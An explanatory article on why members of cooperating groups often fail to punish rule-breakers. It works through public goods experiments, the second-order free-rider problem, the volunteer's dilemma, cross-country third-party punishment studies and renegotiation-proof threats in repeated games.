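# Why members of a cooperating group often do not punish a rule-breaker

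## Violations, sanctions and the cost of punishing

Groups whose members depend on one another usually have rules about what each member owes the rest, and sanctions for breaking them. A sanction is any penalty, from a fine to exclusion, that a group or one of its members imposes on someone for breaking a rule. Economists, biologists and political scientists study sanctions because they help explain why people contribute to things that everyone shares, when each person could benefit without contributing. But punishing someone takes time, money or goodwill, and often nobody does it, even when the violation is plain and the rules allow a penalty.

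Much of the evidence on both points comes from the public goods game, a laboratory experiment. Each group member keeps tokens or puts them into a pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the group.

### The game and its numbers

Four people each receive 20 tokens, which they can exchange for money at the end. Each decides, without seeing what the others do, how many tokens to pay into the pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and gives every member a quarter of the result, whatever that member paid in. One token in the pot therefore returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A member's payoff is:

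payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

A member who pays in a token gets 0.4 back, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. So a member who cares only about their own tokens does best to keep all 20, whatever the others do. If all four do this, each ends with 20, but if they all paid in everything, each would have 0.4 × 80 = 32. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* uses the same numbers to work through the tempting case, in which three members pay in everything and the fourth pays nothing. The pot then returns 24 to each member, so the three contributors have 24 and the fourth, who also kept his 20, has 44.

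In a second stage, the members see what each of them contributed, and anyone may spend tokens to reduce someone else's payoff. Each token spent removes three from the target. Many experiments use this ratio, and according to *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* earlier studies found it sufficient to raise cooperation. Withholding 20 tokens gained the fourth member 12 (44 instead of 32). Four tokens of punishment would cancel that gain. Five would remove 15 and leave him with 29, so a member who expects that much punishment does better to contribute.

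| What the members do | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The same, and one contributor spends 5 on punishment | 19 (the punisher), 24 (the other two) | 29 | 96 |

In the last row, the punisher ends with 19 tokens, one fewer than if nobody had contributed, and the group has 20 fewer than before the punishment. The punishment does good only if the fourth member contributes in later rounds, and the two contributors who spent nothing on punishment will then gain as much from his tokens as the punisher does.

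### Who punishes, and who leaves it to others

The punisher in that last row uses peer punishment: a member gives up some of their own payoff to reduce another member's. British miners did something similar during their 1984 strike. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) quotes a description of mining communities that, to isolate strike breakers, expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs and boycotted shops.

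Third-party punishment is punishment by someone whom the violation did not harm. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, for example, one player receives $20 and either keeps it all or splits it equally with a second player. A third player, who had no share in the $20, then decides whether to take some of the first player's money. Under pool punishment, members pay in advance into a fund or body that punishes on their behalf, much as taxpayers pay for a police force.

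Members can also free ride in two ways. The member who keeps his 20 tokens is a first-order free rider because he does not contribute to the shared good. The two contributors who watch a third pay to punish him are second-order free riders because they contribute to the shared good but not to the punishment. By most everyday standards they are good members of the group, which is partly why their inaction is hard to see and awkward to complain about.

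### Do people punish when it costs them?

Economists who assume that everyone is rational and selfish, and that everyone knows this, predict that the punishment stage will change nothing. In the last round, a punisher would lose tokens and could not benefit from any change in others' later behaviour, so nobody punishes. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody contributes in the last round either. What happens in the ninth round therefore cannot change what happens in the last, so the same reasoning applies to the ninth round and to each earlier round in turn.

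Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction on 112 students at the University of Zurich in early 1996. Their game used the values given above, with groups of four, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Each student played ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without, and some played the punishment rounds first while others played them second. In one version, the groups stayed the same throughout. In the other, a computer reshuffled the participants (normally 24) into new groups every round, so a punisher had almost no chance of benefiting if a free rider later contributed more.

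The price of punishment differed from the flat one-for-three rate. Each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings from that round, and points became more expensive as a punisher assigned more of them, from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. But the result is much the same against a free rider holding 44 tokens: three points cost the punisher 4 tokens and remove 13.2, a little more than the free rider gained by free riding. The instructions used the words "points" and "project" and avoided terms for punishment and free riding.

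The selfish prediction failed badly. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round without punishment, 75 percent of the members of reshuffled groups and 53 percent of the members of fixed groups contributed nothing. In the final round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the members of fixed groups contributed everything they had, while contributions in reshuffled groups were still scattered across the whole range. People evidently expected others to punish, because contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced the punishment stage and dropped as soon as they removed it, before anyone had punished or failed to punish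 in the new condition.

Nobody had announced a rule about how much to contribute, but members behaved as if the others' average were the rule. In fixed groups, someone who fell 14 tokens or more below that average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove two thirds of the round's earnings. Members who gave more than the average received much less punishment, but still some. Researchers call punishment antisocial when the target contributed as much as the punisher or more. Fehr and Gächter counted 125 cases in fixed groups where members punished someone who had held tokens back, and in 89 percent of them the target gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. In reshuffled groups, where the target faced new people, the figure was still 78 percent of 368 cases.

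Without the punishment stage, contributions collapse even though many people are willing to cooperate. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to members who are willing to contribute if others do, but prefer to contribute slightly less than the others. If enough members aim slightly below the average, the average falls. Without punishment, a cooperator who resents a free rider can respond only by holding back tokens, which hurts the other cooperators just as much. Punishment lets her target only the free rider.

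Punishment lowered earnings at first. In the first round, groups with the punishment stage earned roughly 40 percent less than groups without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onward, and their advantage was about 20 percent by the final round. Reshuffled groups earned more only in the last two rounds, and their advantage reached about 10 percent. A group that plays for only a few rounds may well earn less if its members can punish.

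### Punishment without a future

People in the reshuffled groups still had a small chance of meeting again, and some may have punished with this in mind. In the longer working paper of the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) describe two further sessions that removed this chance. They grouped 48 more students so that no two met twice, and told them so. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the reshuffled groups, and members went on punishing even in the final round.

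The same two economists published another experiment in 2002, with a flat price of one token for every three taken from the target. No subject met another more than once, so nobody could use punishment to build a reputation (Elster 2005). Macmillan's textbook figure *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, drawn from the 2002 data, shows that contributions again rose from round to round with punishment and fell without it. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* compares these results with those of a later experiment that kept punishment hidden until the last round was over. People punished about as much there, although targets could not learn from punishment they did not know about, so the wish to reform free riders for later rounds can hardly be the whole motive.

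Anger is a likelier motive. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people to imagine that they and two others had each contributed between 14 and 18 francs to a shared project while a fourth member contributed 2, and that they then ran into this fourth member. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median rating for anger and annoyance was 6. When the first three had contributed only 3 to 7 francs each, the median was 4. Answers about an imagined meeting don't prove that anger motivated the punishers in the actual game, but the reported anger, like the punishment, was stronger when the shortfall was bigger.

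Not everyone punishes, however. Carpenter, Matthews and Ong'ong'a (2004), in *Why Punish?*, report an experiment in which members could punish free riders both in their own group and outside it. About a third of the participants consistently did both, about half punished only inside their own group, and the remaining 20 percent effectively never punished. Elster also stresses that many subjects in Fehr's experiments were consistently selfish. Cooperation can survive even if only some members punish, because a selfish member who expects punishment from a few others has a selfish reason to contribute.

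### Four reasons why nobody punishes

Many people will punish a rule-breaker even when doing so leaves them worse off, and cooperation usually improves when they can punish. Why, then, do groups so often not punish when they could?

Part of the answer is that the laboratory made punishing easier than it is in most workplaces or villages. Fehr and Gächter showed every member exactly what each of the others had contributed, and they gave members the option to punish in every round. They never told members who had punished them, and they shuffled the order of the contributions on the screen each round so that nobody could follow a particular person from one round to the next. Punishers therefore had no reason to fear being singled out for retaliation.

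Suppose one member has kept his 20 tokens, the other three have contributed, and nobody spends anything on punishment. An observer sees payoffs of 44, 24, 24 and 24, but at least four different things could have led to this outcome.

The three may not have known that anyone broke the rule. Perhaps they saw only the total in the pot, or saw a low contribution and could not tell whether it was cheating or a mistake. Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment to exclude this case, but the quality of information matters a good deal. In *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, 252 people played a similar game in groups of six, and in half of the sessions they received noisy information about who had contributed. Punishment that required agreement within the group did not promote cooperation under those conditions.

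Alternatively, all three contributors may have noticed and thought that the free rider deserved to lose 15 tokens, but each preferred that someone else spend the 5 tokens to punish. This is second-order free riding. A contributor who keeps quiet because she fears revenge is also a second-order free rider if she would be glad to see another member punish, since she is avoiding the risk of revenge as well as the loss of 5 tokens.

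They may instead have judged it wrong to punish. One might accept the free rider's excuse, another might find a loss of 15 tokens too harsh, and a third might think that the matter is none of her business, or that only some recognised authority has the right to act. If punishing were free, second-order free riders, who only wanted to save their 5 tokens, would do it, but people who think it wrong would still refuse.

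Finally, the members may have discussed the violation and agreed on a waiver, which is a decision not to impose a sanction that the rules allow or require. In the game's final round, a waiver makes nobody worse off once the violation has happened. The would-be punisher keeps 24 tokens instead of 19, the free rider keeps 44 instead of 29, and the other two contributors have 24 either way. But all three contributors would have been better off if the free rider had believed beforehand that they would never grant a waiver.

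Members may also fail to punish for several reasons at once. One may look away, another may wait for someone else to act, and a third may feel sorry for the offender. The remedy depends on which reason dominates. Better monitoring helps a group that fails to notice violations, but it does nothing when the members all know and are waiting for each other to act. In that case, making punishment less burdensome for the punisher or giving a named person the duty to act might help. None of these measures helps much if the members would unanimously agree to waive the penalty, because by then none of them wants it.

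## Why each member gains by leaving punishment to others

Sociologists use the term "second-order free-rider problem" for a short argument which implies that members will leave the burden of punishing to others.

### The argument and its premises

In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups can get their members to contribute by rewarding those who do or penalising those who do not. The sociologist Pamela Oliver pointed out in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980) that someone has to provide the rewards and penalties, and that the whole group benefits when someone does. Providing them is therefore also a shared good, and members free-ride on it by leaving the work to others.

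The argument has four premises:

1. Punishing costs the punisher something.
2. Its benefit, which is that people contribute more afterwards, reaches every member, including those who did not punish.
3. The punisher's own share of that benefit is smaller than the cost.
4. Nothing else rewards a member for punishing or penalises a member for abstaining.

If all four hold, a member who cares only about her own payoff never punishes, whatever the others do. Potential violators can work this out too, so the option to punish deters nobody and contributions collapse.

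The first premise is nearly always true, since punishing at least takes time and uses up goodwill. The second is true of a pot that everyone shares equally, but less so when one person bears most of the harm. If an employee's deskmate keeps leaving his work to her, she would get most of the benefit if he were disciplined, so she, unlike the rest of the office, has a reason to complain. The fourth premise fails if punishing improves a member's reputation, or if the group also punishes members who don't punish rule-breakers.

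Oliver also argued that a group that wants everyone to contribute does better with penalties than with rewards, because it has to punish only those who break the rule but would have to reward every contributor. But she expected groups to use penalties unevenly and in cycles, and she warned that the resentment they cause could damage the cooperation they were meant to protect.

Douglas Heckathorn, another sociologist, treated contributing and punishing as two separate decisions in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (1989). A member can therefore contribute nothing and still punish others for contributing nothing, which he called hypocritical cooperation. This can be in her own interest. In the four-member game, a member who pays 20 tokens into the pot gets 8 back, so contributing costs her 12 tokens every round. Punishing another free rider costs her 5 tokens once,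 and if he then contributes 20 tokens a round, she gains 8 each round.

### Punishing can pay, but waiting pays more

The hypocrite's sums already contradict the third premise, because her share of the benefit (8) is larger than her cost (5). The same is true for a contributor. Suppose that two rounds remain, that the three contributors will pay in everything in both, and that the free rider will do so in the second round if someone spends 5 tokens on punishing him in the first. A contributor then earns:

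| | This round | Next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| She punishes | 19 | 32 | 51 |
| Another contributor punishes | 24 | 32 | 56 |

A contributor who punishes the free rider ends up 3 tokens better off than if nobody had punished. But she would have 5 more tokens if another contributor had punished instead. If two of them punish, the second wastes 5 tokens, since the free rider was going to contribute everything anyway.

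This is a volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Only one person needs to make a sacrifice for everyone to benefit. Each person would rather make it than have no one do so, but would most like someone else to make it. Witnesses to a road accident are in this position when each could call an ambulance but assumes someone else already has.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the size of the group, the number of rounds left and the violator's response. Suppose the experimenter still multiplies the pot by 1.6, but the group has n members. If the violator goes back to contributing 20 tokens, each member receives 32/n tokens from that contribution. With six members, that is 5.3 tokens, barely more than the cost of punishing. With seven, it is 4.6, so one round of renewed contribution no longer covers the punisher's cost.

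Rule-breakers may also reform only partly. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, punished members gave an average of 4.6 tokens more in the next round, which earned each of the others 1.84 tokens. A punisher who spent 5 tokens would need three such rounds to recover them. A selfish member has no reason to punish in the final round or in reshuffled groups, but she often has one in the early rounds of a lasting group if nobody else will punish.

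### How often nobody volunteers

One solution is for one particular contributor always to punish while the other two never do. This arrangement is stable because the punisher would lose 3 tokens by stopping, and either of the others would lose 5 by joining in. But there are three such arrangements, one for each contributor, and the rules of the game don't specify which one the members should choose.

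If the members cannot talk and have no way to tell each other apart, it makes sense to look for an arrangement in which they all behave alike. In this arrangement, called a symmetric mixed equilibrium, every member punishes with the same probability, and no member could do better by changing only her own behaviour.

Let there be k possible punishers. Punishing costs c, and each of the k gains b if at least one of them punishes. Let q be the probability that a given member abstains. A member who punishes gets b − c for certain. One who abstains gets b unless all k − 1 others abstain too, which happens with probability q^(k−1). She is willing to leave the choice to chance only if punishing and abstaining are worth the same to her:

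b − c = b × (1 − q^(k−1))

It follows that q^(k−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(k−1)). The violation goes unpunished when all k members abstain, which has the probability

q^k = (c/b)^(k/(k−1))

With c = 5 and b = 8, this gives:

| Possible punishers | Chance that a given member punishes | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

A contributor who knew that she was the only possible punisher would always act, because the benefit of 8 tokens exceeds the cost of 5. With two possible punishers, the violator has a 39 percent chance of escaping. With three, as in the four-member game, he escapes about half the time, and the chance approaches 62.5 percent (c/b) as the number of possible punishers grows. Each contributor still gains 3 tokens on average, the same as if she were the only possible punisher.

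Lowering the cost of punishment makes it much more likely that someone will punish the violator. If punishing cost 1 token instead of 5, a violator facing three possible punishers would go unpunished only 4 percent of the time.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The members are selfish and identical, they all know c and b, and they decide at the same moment without talking. One act of punishment is enough, the violator always responds to it, and he never takes revenge. The calculation also keeps b at 8 for any group size. Ten possible punishers and one violator make a group of eleven, and the experimenter would have to multiply the pot by 4.4 for b to be 8. With the usual multiplier of 1.6, each member would gain only 2.9 tokens from a restored contribution, and no selfish member would spend 5 to get it in a single round.

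The outcome also depends on the assumption that everyone decides at once. If members act in a fixed order and can see what the earlier ones did, the last member will punish when nobody else has, so the earlier ones can leave it to her. Without a fixed order, members who can watch one another may each wait for someone else to punish first, which delays the punishment but does not prevent it.

### When one member is the obvious punisher

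Members of real groups are seldom identical. One may have more authority, less to fear from the violator or more to lose if the violation continues. If everyone knows about such a difference, it can determine who punishes the violator, even without any discussion.

Theory alone does not guarantee that the member with the lowest cost will be the one who punishes. Suppose punishing costs one contributor 4 tokens and the other two 5 each, and b is still 8. In one equilibrium, all three still decide at random whether to punish, and the low-cost member punishes only 12 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for each of the others. The others must be fairly likely to punish, because otherwise she would punish every time.

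In *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment* (2013), Przepiorka and Diekmann ran an experiment in which one punisher was enough to punish a wrongdoer. When one member lost less by punishing than the others would, the group tended to leave the job to that member without discussion, which made punishment more effective and less wasteful. The biologists Raihani and Bshary had already argued in *The evolution of punishment in n-player public goods games* (2011) that researchers should treat punishment in groups as a volunteer's dilemma, in which punishers and non-punishers can coexist.

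Inequality of this kind may also help explain punishment among animals. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, mentions superb fairy wrens, which punish subordinates for failing to help, and meerkats, which punish subordinates for becoming pregnant. A dominant animal risks little by attacking a weaker one, and no other member of the group can punish as easily.

A group that relies on its strongest member to punish has a problem when that member is absent or breaks the rule. The group can also choose its punisher deliberately, or use pool punishment, which the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi used in his experiments.

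### Does punishing repay its cost in lasting groups?

Roberts argues that many experiments with fixed groups pose no second-order dilemma about whether to punish, because punishers gain more than they spend. He assumes that punished free riders increase their contributions until the net cost of the increase equals the loss from the punishment.

In one worked example, a group has three members and the experimenter doubles their contributions. Each unit contributed costs the contributor a net 0.33 and gives every other member 0.67. A punisher spends 1 unit to take 3 from a free rider, who then contributes 9 more units over the following rounds, at a net cost equal to the 3 units taken (9 × 0.33 = 3). The punisher receives 6 units from those contributions, six times what she spent. If her 1 unit took only 1 from the free rider, she would still get back twice what she spent.

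Punishment returns less in the four-member game. Each unit contributed costs the contributor 0.6 and gives the others 0.4 each, so on Roberts's assumption a token spent on punishment returns 2 tokens to the punisher at the usual rate of three for one. At one for one it returns only 0.67, and the punisher loses. The profit therefore depends heavily on terms the experimenter chooses, and Roberts notes that researchers commonly use the three-for-one rate without justifying it.

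A member may still be tempted to wait for others to punish, even when punishing is profitable. If every act of punishment brings the same further improvement, a member gains by punishing whatever the others do, so there is no dilemma. But members still face the volunteer's dilemma if the first act achieves everything that punishment can achieve. Roberts considers both cases and finds that in the second, a population should settle into a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers. With the usual rate, and a contribution that takes as much from the giver as it brings each of the others, about two thirds of the population would be punishers. The formula for two possible punishers gives the same result, with each abstaining with a probability of one third, so a violation goes unpunished one time in nine.

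The weak point is Roberts's assumption that free riders contribute more after being punished. A selfish free rider has a reason to do so only if he expects to be punished again for not contributing, and he will expect that only if he thinks someone will be willing to punish him. Fehr and Gächter's subjects usually did give more after being punished, so the assumption is roughly right about people, but relying on it means taking for granted much of what the second-order argument gives reason to doubt. Roberts also assumes that enough rounds remain for the extra contributions to be made, and that contributions are not already at their maximum.

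Direct benefit to the punisher also cannot explain why people punish strangers they will never meet again. Roberts suggests that evolution and culture gave people punitive emotions because punishing benefited the punisher in lasting groups, and that people still feel these emotions in laboratory experiments where punishing brings them no benefit. This is plausible, but an experiment in which people punish strangers is not enough to distinguish it from other explanations of why they get angry.

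### What happens when more people could punish

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that in larger groups, each member will punish less often and the violator will be more likely to escape punishment altogether. Experiments mostly support the first prediction and contradict the second.

Many of these experiments use third parties. Two players can each send points to the other, and the experimenter triples what they send. Both do well if both send, but each does better by keeping the points, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a player who keeps the points is called a defector. Third parties can then pay to reduce the players' payoffs.

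In *Group Size Effect and Over-Punishment in the Case of Third Party Enforcement*, Kamei (2018) ran such a game with 144 students in York. Each decided what to do when one, two, four and ten third parties were present, in an order that varied between sessions. A player who defected against a cooperator ended with 55 points instead of 45. Each punishment point cost a third party 1 point and the target 3, so cancelling the 10-point gain took a little over three punishment points in total.

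More than half of the third parties punished this kind of defector at every group size. As the number of third parties rose, each spent slightly less on punishment on average, but the total rose substantially. With one third party, players still earned more by defecting. With two, they earned more by cooperating if the other player cooperated, but not if the other defected. With four or ten, they earned more by cooperating whatever the other player did. The share of players who sent their points rose from 47.9 percent with one third party to 70.8 percent with ten.

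When there were ten third parties, they punished too much. Defectors lost far more than was needed to deter them, and some cooperators were hurt as well. Kamei attributes this to third parties punishing more when they expect the others to punish more. A player in a volunteer's dilemma would punish less when she expects others to do it.

In other experiments, too, individuals punished less when more people could punish. According to Kamei, Carpenter found in 2007 that each member of a larger group spent less on punishing free riders in the group. Lewisch and colleagues (2011) raised the number of third parties from one to two in a game where one player divides a sum of money as he likes. Each third party punished less, but total punishment rose. *Sanction Enforcement among Third Parties* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2023) mentions a later experiment by Liu and colleagues in which individual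 punishment also fell as the number of third parties grew.

Whether the punishers decide separately seems to matter. *Altruistic Norm Enforcement and Decision-Making Format in a Dilemma* (Kamei, 2017) reports an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment in which two independent third parties could punish enough to enforce cooperation. A single third party could not, and neither could a pair who had to decide jointly.

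These experiments test whether people who want a violator punished, for whatever reason, do less about it when others could also act. They do, but not by enough for violators to benefit from having more onlookers. The experiments are not a clean test of the formula, because the third parties gained no points from punishing. This made b zero, so a selfish third party would never have punished at any group size. Each additional punishment point also reduced the defector's points further, so one punisher was not necessarily enough.

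### Third parties in India and the United Kingdom

Most of this evidence comes from Western students. In *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) ran the same experiment with 254 students in Newcastle, England, and 262 at Ashoka University in Sonipat, India. Two players each had 40 points and could send 16 to the other, and the experimenter tripled any points sent. If both sent, each ended with 72. If only one did, the sender ended with 24 and the player who kept his points ended with 88.

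Some groups had one third party and others had three. In another version, the three could also punish one another. Each third party had 60 points and could spend up to 10 on punishing a player, at the usual rate of three for one. Third parties stated in advance what they would do after each possible outcome. Everyone was anonymous and played only once, so punishing could not win anyone a reputation or a better partner.

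Alone, 83 percent of the third parties in Newcastle punished a defector who had exploited a cooperator, against 37 percent in Sonipat. With three third parties, those in Newcastle punished him significantly less often and less severely, while those in Sonipat did not. These are the average results in points after punishment:

| | Newcastle, one third party | Newcastle, three | Sonipat, one third party | Sonipat, three |
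|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a cooperator whose partner cooperated | 70.4 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 66.9 |
| Payoff of a defector whose partner cooperated | 76.3 | 66.0 | 84.2 | 67.7 |
| Spent by each third party on punishing that defector | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The last row follows from the payoffs in the row above it. For a single third party, the figures differ slightly from the study's averages of 4.09 and 1.12, which were calculated session by session.

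In both countries, the defector lost more in total when three people could punish him than when only one could. In Newcastle he lost 22 points with three third parties and 12 with one, although each of the three spent about 40 percent less on punishment than a lone third party. Defecting against a cooperator was clearly profitable in both countries when there was one third party, but when there were three, it earned about as much as cooperating. A player who expected the other to defect still did better by defecting too.

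The Newcastle results look like second-order free riding. The players expected each third party to punish about as often in a group of three as alone. Lone third parties punished the exploitative defector 95 percent as often as the players expected, but those in groups of three did so only 55 percent as often. In Sonipat, the figure was no lower for groups of three (53 percent) than for lone third parties (46 percent).

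The simplest explanation for the difference between the two places is that third parties in Sonipat punished so little when alone that they had little punishment to cut when others could also punish. Someone who would not have punished anyway cannot free ride on other punishers.

Kamei and colleagues also consider whether third parties dislike unequal payoffs. A third party with 60 points may resent a defector who has 88, and three third parties can share the cost of reducing his payoff, so each should spend less. The Newcastle results fit this explanation, but defectors there still ended up with far more than the people they had exploited, even after punishment.

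The paper's preferred explanation is conformity, meaning that each third party wants to punish about as much as others do. In the simplest version of the model, a third party spends p̄ − 1/(2φ) on punishment, where p̄ is the average that others spend and φ measures how much she cares about matching them. Everyone therefore aims a little below the average, much as Fischbacher and Gächter's contributors did. If the customary level of punishment is lower in India, people who conform to it will punish less. But the model takes the customary level as given, so it does not explain why that level should fall when there is more than one third party, an effect the paper takes from Kamei's earlier experiment.

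Family structure might explain why the customary levels differ. The economist Benjamin Enke argues that people whose ancestors lived in tightly knit extended families are less inclined to punish on behalf of strangers. On his 0-to-1 index of such ties, the United Kingdom scores 0.023 and India 0.776. In a questionnaire after the experiment, the students in Sonipat were indeed less willing than those in Newcastle to punish unfair treatment of others, relative to their willingness to punish unfair treatment of themselves. Otto, in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, also describes societies as enforcing cooperation in vastly different ways. Still, a comparison of two universities cannot show that family structure is the cause. Ashoka's students are also hardly typical of India, since its fees were about 55 times those of the University of Delhi. Kamei and colleagues accept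 that the specific causes remain unclear.

*Collective Sanction Enforcement* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that third parties in India punished violators significantly more when others were present. The 2025 version describes most of the increases as not statistically significant. This caution is warranted because the difference between the countries comes almost entirely from the third parties who decided alone, and there were only 23 of them in Newcastle and 19 in Sonipat. Groups of three third parties treated the exploitative defector almost identically in the two countries, leaving him with 66.0 points in Newcastle and 67.7 in Sonipat.

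## Why a group waives a sanction it has threatened

The third parties in Newcastle and Sonipat each decided alone whether to punish. The members of a committee or a council of ministers decide together and share the burden of punishing, so they avoid the volunteer's dilemma. They still often drop penalties they have threatened, because by the time they meet, the violation is past and the penalty may hurt them as well as the violator. A violator who foresees this has little reason to take the threat seriously.

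### Threats that a single member would abandon

Game theorists usually judge whether a threat is believable by asking whether the plan behind it is subgame perfect. A plan is subgame perfect if, at every point the game could reach, even after a violation, no player would gain by being the only one to depart from it. A contributor's threat to punish a free rider in the final round fails this test because she would be better off keeping the tokens she would use to punish.

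If the game has no known last round, the group can also threaten members who refuse to punish. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes an older scheme in which the others punish a violator for just long enough to wipe out his gain, then punish anyone who refuses to take part, anyone who refuses to punish the refuser, and so on. These threats can fail if players care less about later rounds than about the present one. In one of the paper's examples, the punisher gets −2 a round while the violator gets 0. The threat against a reluctant punisher must therefore be harsher than the original punishment, and the next threat harsher again. Making punishments longer eventually stops helping, because players give distant rounds so little weight.

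For groups of three or more, Fudenberg and Maskin add a reward. For a set number of rounds, the others hold the violator to the lowest payoff they can force on him. Afterwards, everyone except him receives a small permanent bonus. A punisher who refuses becomes the next target and loses her bonus. This scheme works only if the group can treat its members differently. It fails in another of their examples, where three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can punish one without hurting all three equally.

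Abreu (1988) proved in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* that a group's plans for deterring rule-breaking can be simple. A group of n players needs only n + 1 plans, one for normal times and one for punishing each player. A player faces the same punishment whatever he did wrong, and if he resists it, the others restart it.

In the four-member game, the simplest threat is that everyone stops contributing for good after the first violation. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a token in the next round. It is lower if members are impatient or think the game may end soon. A free rider gains 12 tokens once (44 instead of 32) and then loses 12 in every later round (20 instead of 32). The threat deters him if

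12 ≤ 12 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat is also subgame perfect, because no member would gain by starting to contribute again alone.

### Threats that the whole group would abandon

However, a member can propose that the group overlook the violation and resume cooperating, which would give each of the four 32 tokens a round instead of 20. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that players who believe they can sustain cooperation are unlikely to give it up because one of them once cheated, even if they agreed beforehand that they would.

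As a remedy, they propose a stricter test. A subgame-perfect plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes a course of play that every player likes less than another course in the same plan. A past violation can still determine what happens next, but it cannot commit the players to a course that is worse for all of them. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*.

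A threat can be credible if the punishers gain from carrying it out. In Farrell and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets −1 and the other gets 3. A player who has cheated must do penance by cooperating while the other defects. The innocent player gets 3, more than the 2 she would get by forgiving him. The cheater accepts −1 because the penance starts again if he defects. If the penance lasts one round, defecting gains him 1 now but loses him 3 in the next round. He therefore complies if the discount factor δ, the weight he gives the next round's payoff relative to the current one, is at least 1/3.

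Farrell conjectured in 1983 that no cooperation in the repeated prisoners' dilemma would survive renegotiation. A review of van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* calls the conjecture "spectacularly wrong".

For two-player games in general, Farrell and Maskin require a punishment that leaves the cheater worse off than he would be under cooperation, even if he responds as well as he can, and leaves the other player at least as well off. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

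### Forgiveness in the four-member game

Penance doesn't work so well among four people. Suppose one member kept his tokens in the last round, and the group must now decide how to treat him. These are the payoffs for the coming round:

| What the members do | Violator gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| They forgive him and all four contribute | 32 | 32 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |
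| Only the violator contributes | 8 | 28 |
| He pays the others 15 in total and all four contribute | 17 | 37 |
| He refuses to pay, and the other three contribute without him | 20 | 32 |

If everyone stops contributing, each punisher loses 12 tokens a round, so all four prefer to forgive. If only the violator contributes, the others have 28 tokens each, 4 fewer than they would have if they forgave.

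Nor would any other pattern of contributions make all three punishers willing. Together they have

60 + 1.2 × (the violator's contribution) + 0.2 × (their own combined contributions).

This reaches its maximum of 96, or 32 each, only when all four contribute everything, which is the same as forgiving him.

Two of the three innocent members could still gain at the third's expense. If the violator and one innocent member contribute while the other two keep their tokens, those two have 36 each and would refuse to forgive. The threat could then pass a test that rejects a threat only if everyone wants to cancel it. But the innocent contributor would have only 16, and it's hard to see why she would accept this. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their test suits groups of three or more, where some members could renegotiate without the rest.

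A payment avoids these difficulties. If the violator must pay 15 tokens before the group readmits him, each of the others gains 5, so they don't want to waive the payment. Breaking the rule gains him 12 tokens now and costs him 15 in the next round, which deters him if δ is at least 0.8.

He pays because the others exclude him from the pot until he does. Suppose the experimenter still multiplies their contributions by 1.6 but now divides the result among the three of them. Each still has 32 tokens, so they can wait without losing anything, while he has only his own 20. Paying now instead of one round later costs him 3 tokens in this round (17 instead of 20) and gains him 15 in the next (32 instead of 17), so he pays at once if δ is at least 0.2.

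Waiting is harder for a group that needs the violator's contributions. Suppose each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each member, whatever the group's size. Three contributors then have 24 each while he is out. They would lose 8 tokens by waiting a round for a payment of 5, so they would rather let him back in for free. With a payment of 27, or 9 each, waiting would be worthwhile if δ is at least 0.89. A group that depends on the violator may therefore have to demand a larger payment to be believed.

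If the other members cannot keep the rule-breaker out and have to stop contributing to put pressure on him, each of them loses 12 tokens for every round they wait. Even if he gave them all 32 tokens from the round in which they let him return, they would get less than 11 each.

### How many countries can sustain a treaty

Countries that want to reduce pollution have a similar problem. No third party can enforce a treaty between them, and this is the starting point of *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994). In one of the paper's two models, countries repeatedly choose how much pollution to cut, and the punishments must be renegotiation-proof. A text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization works through a model of this kind.

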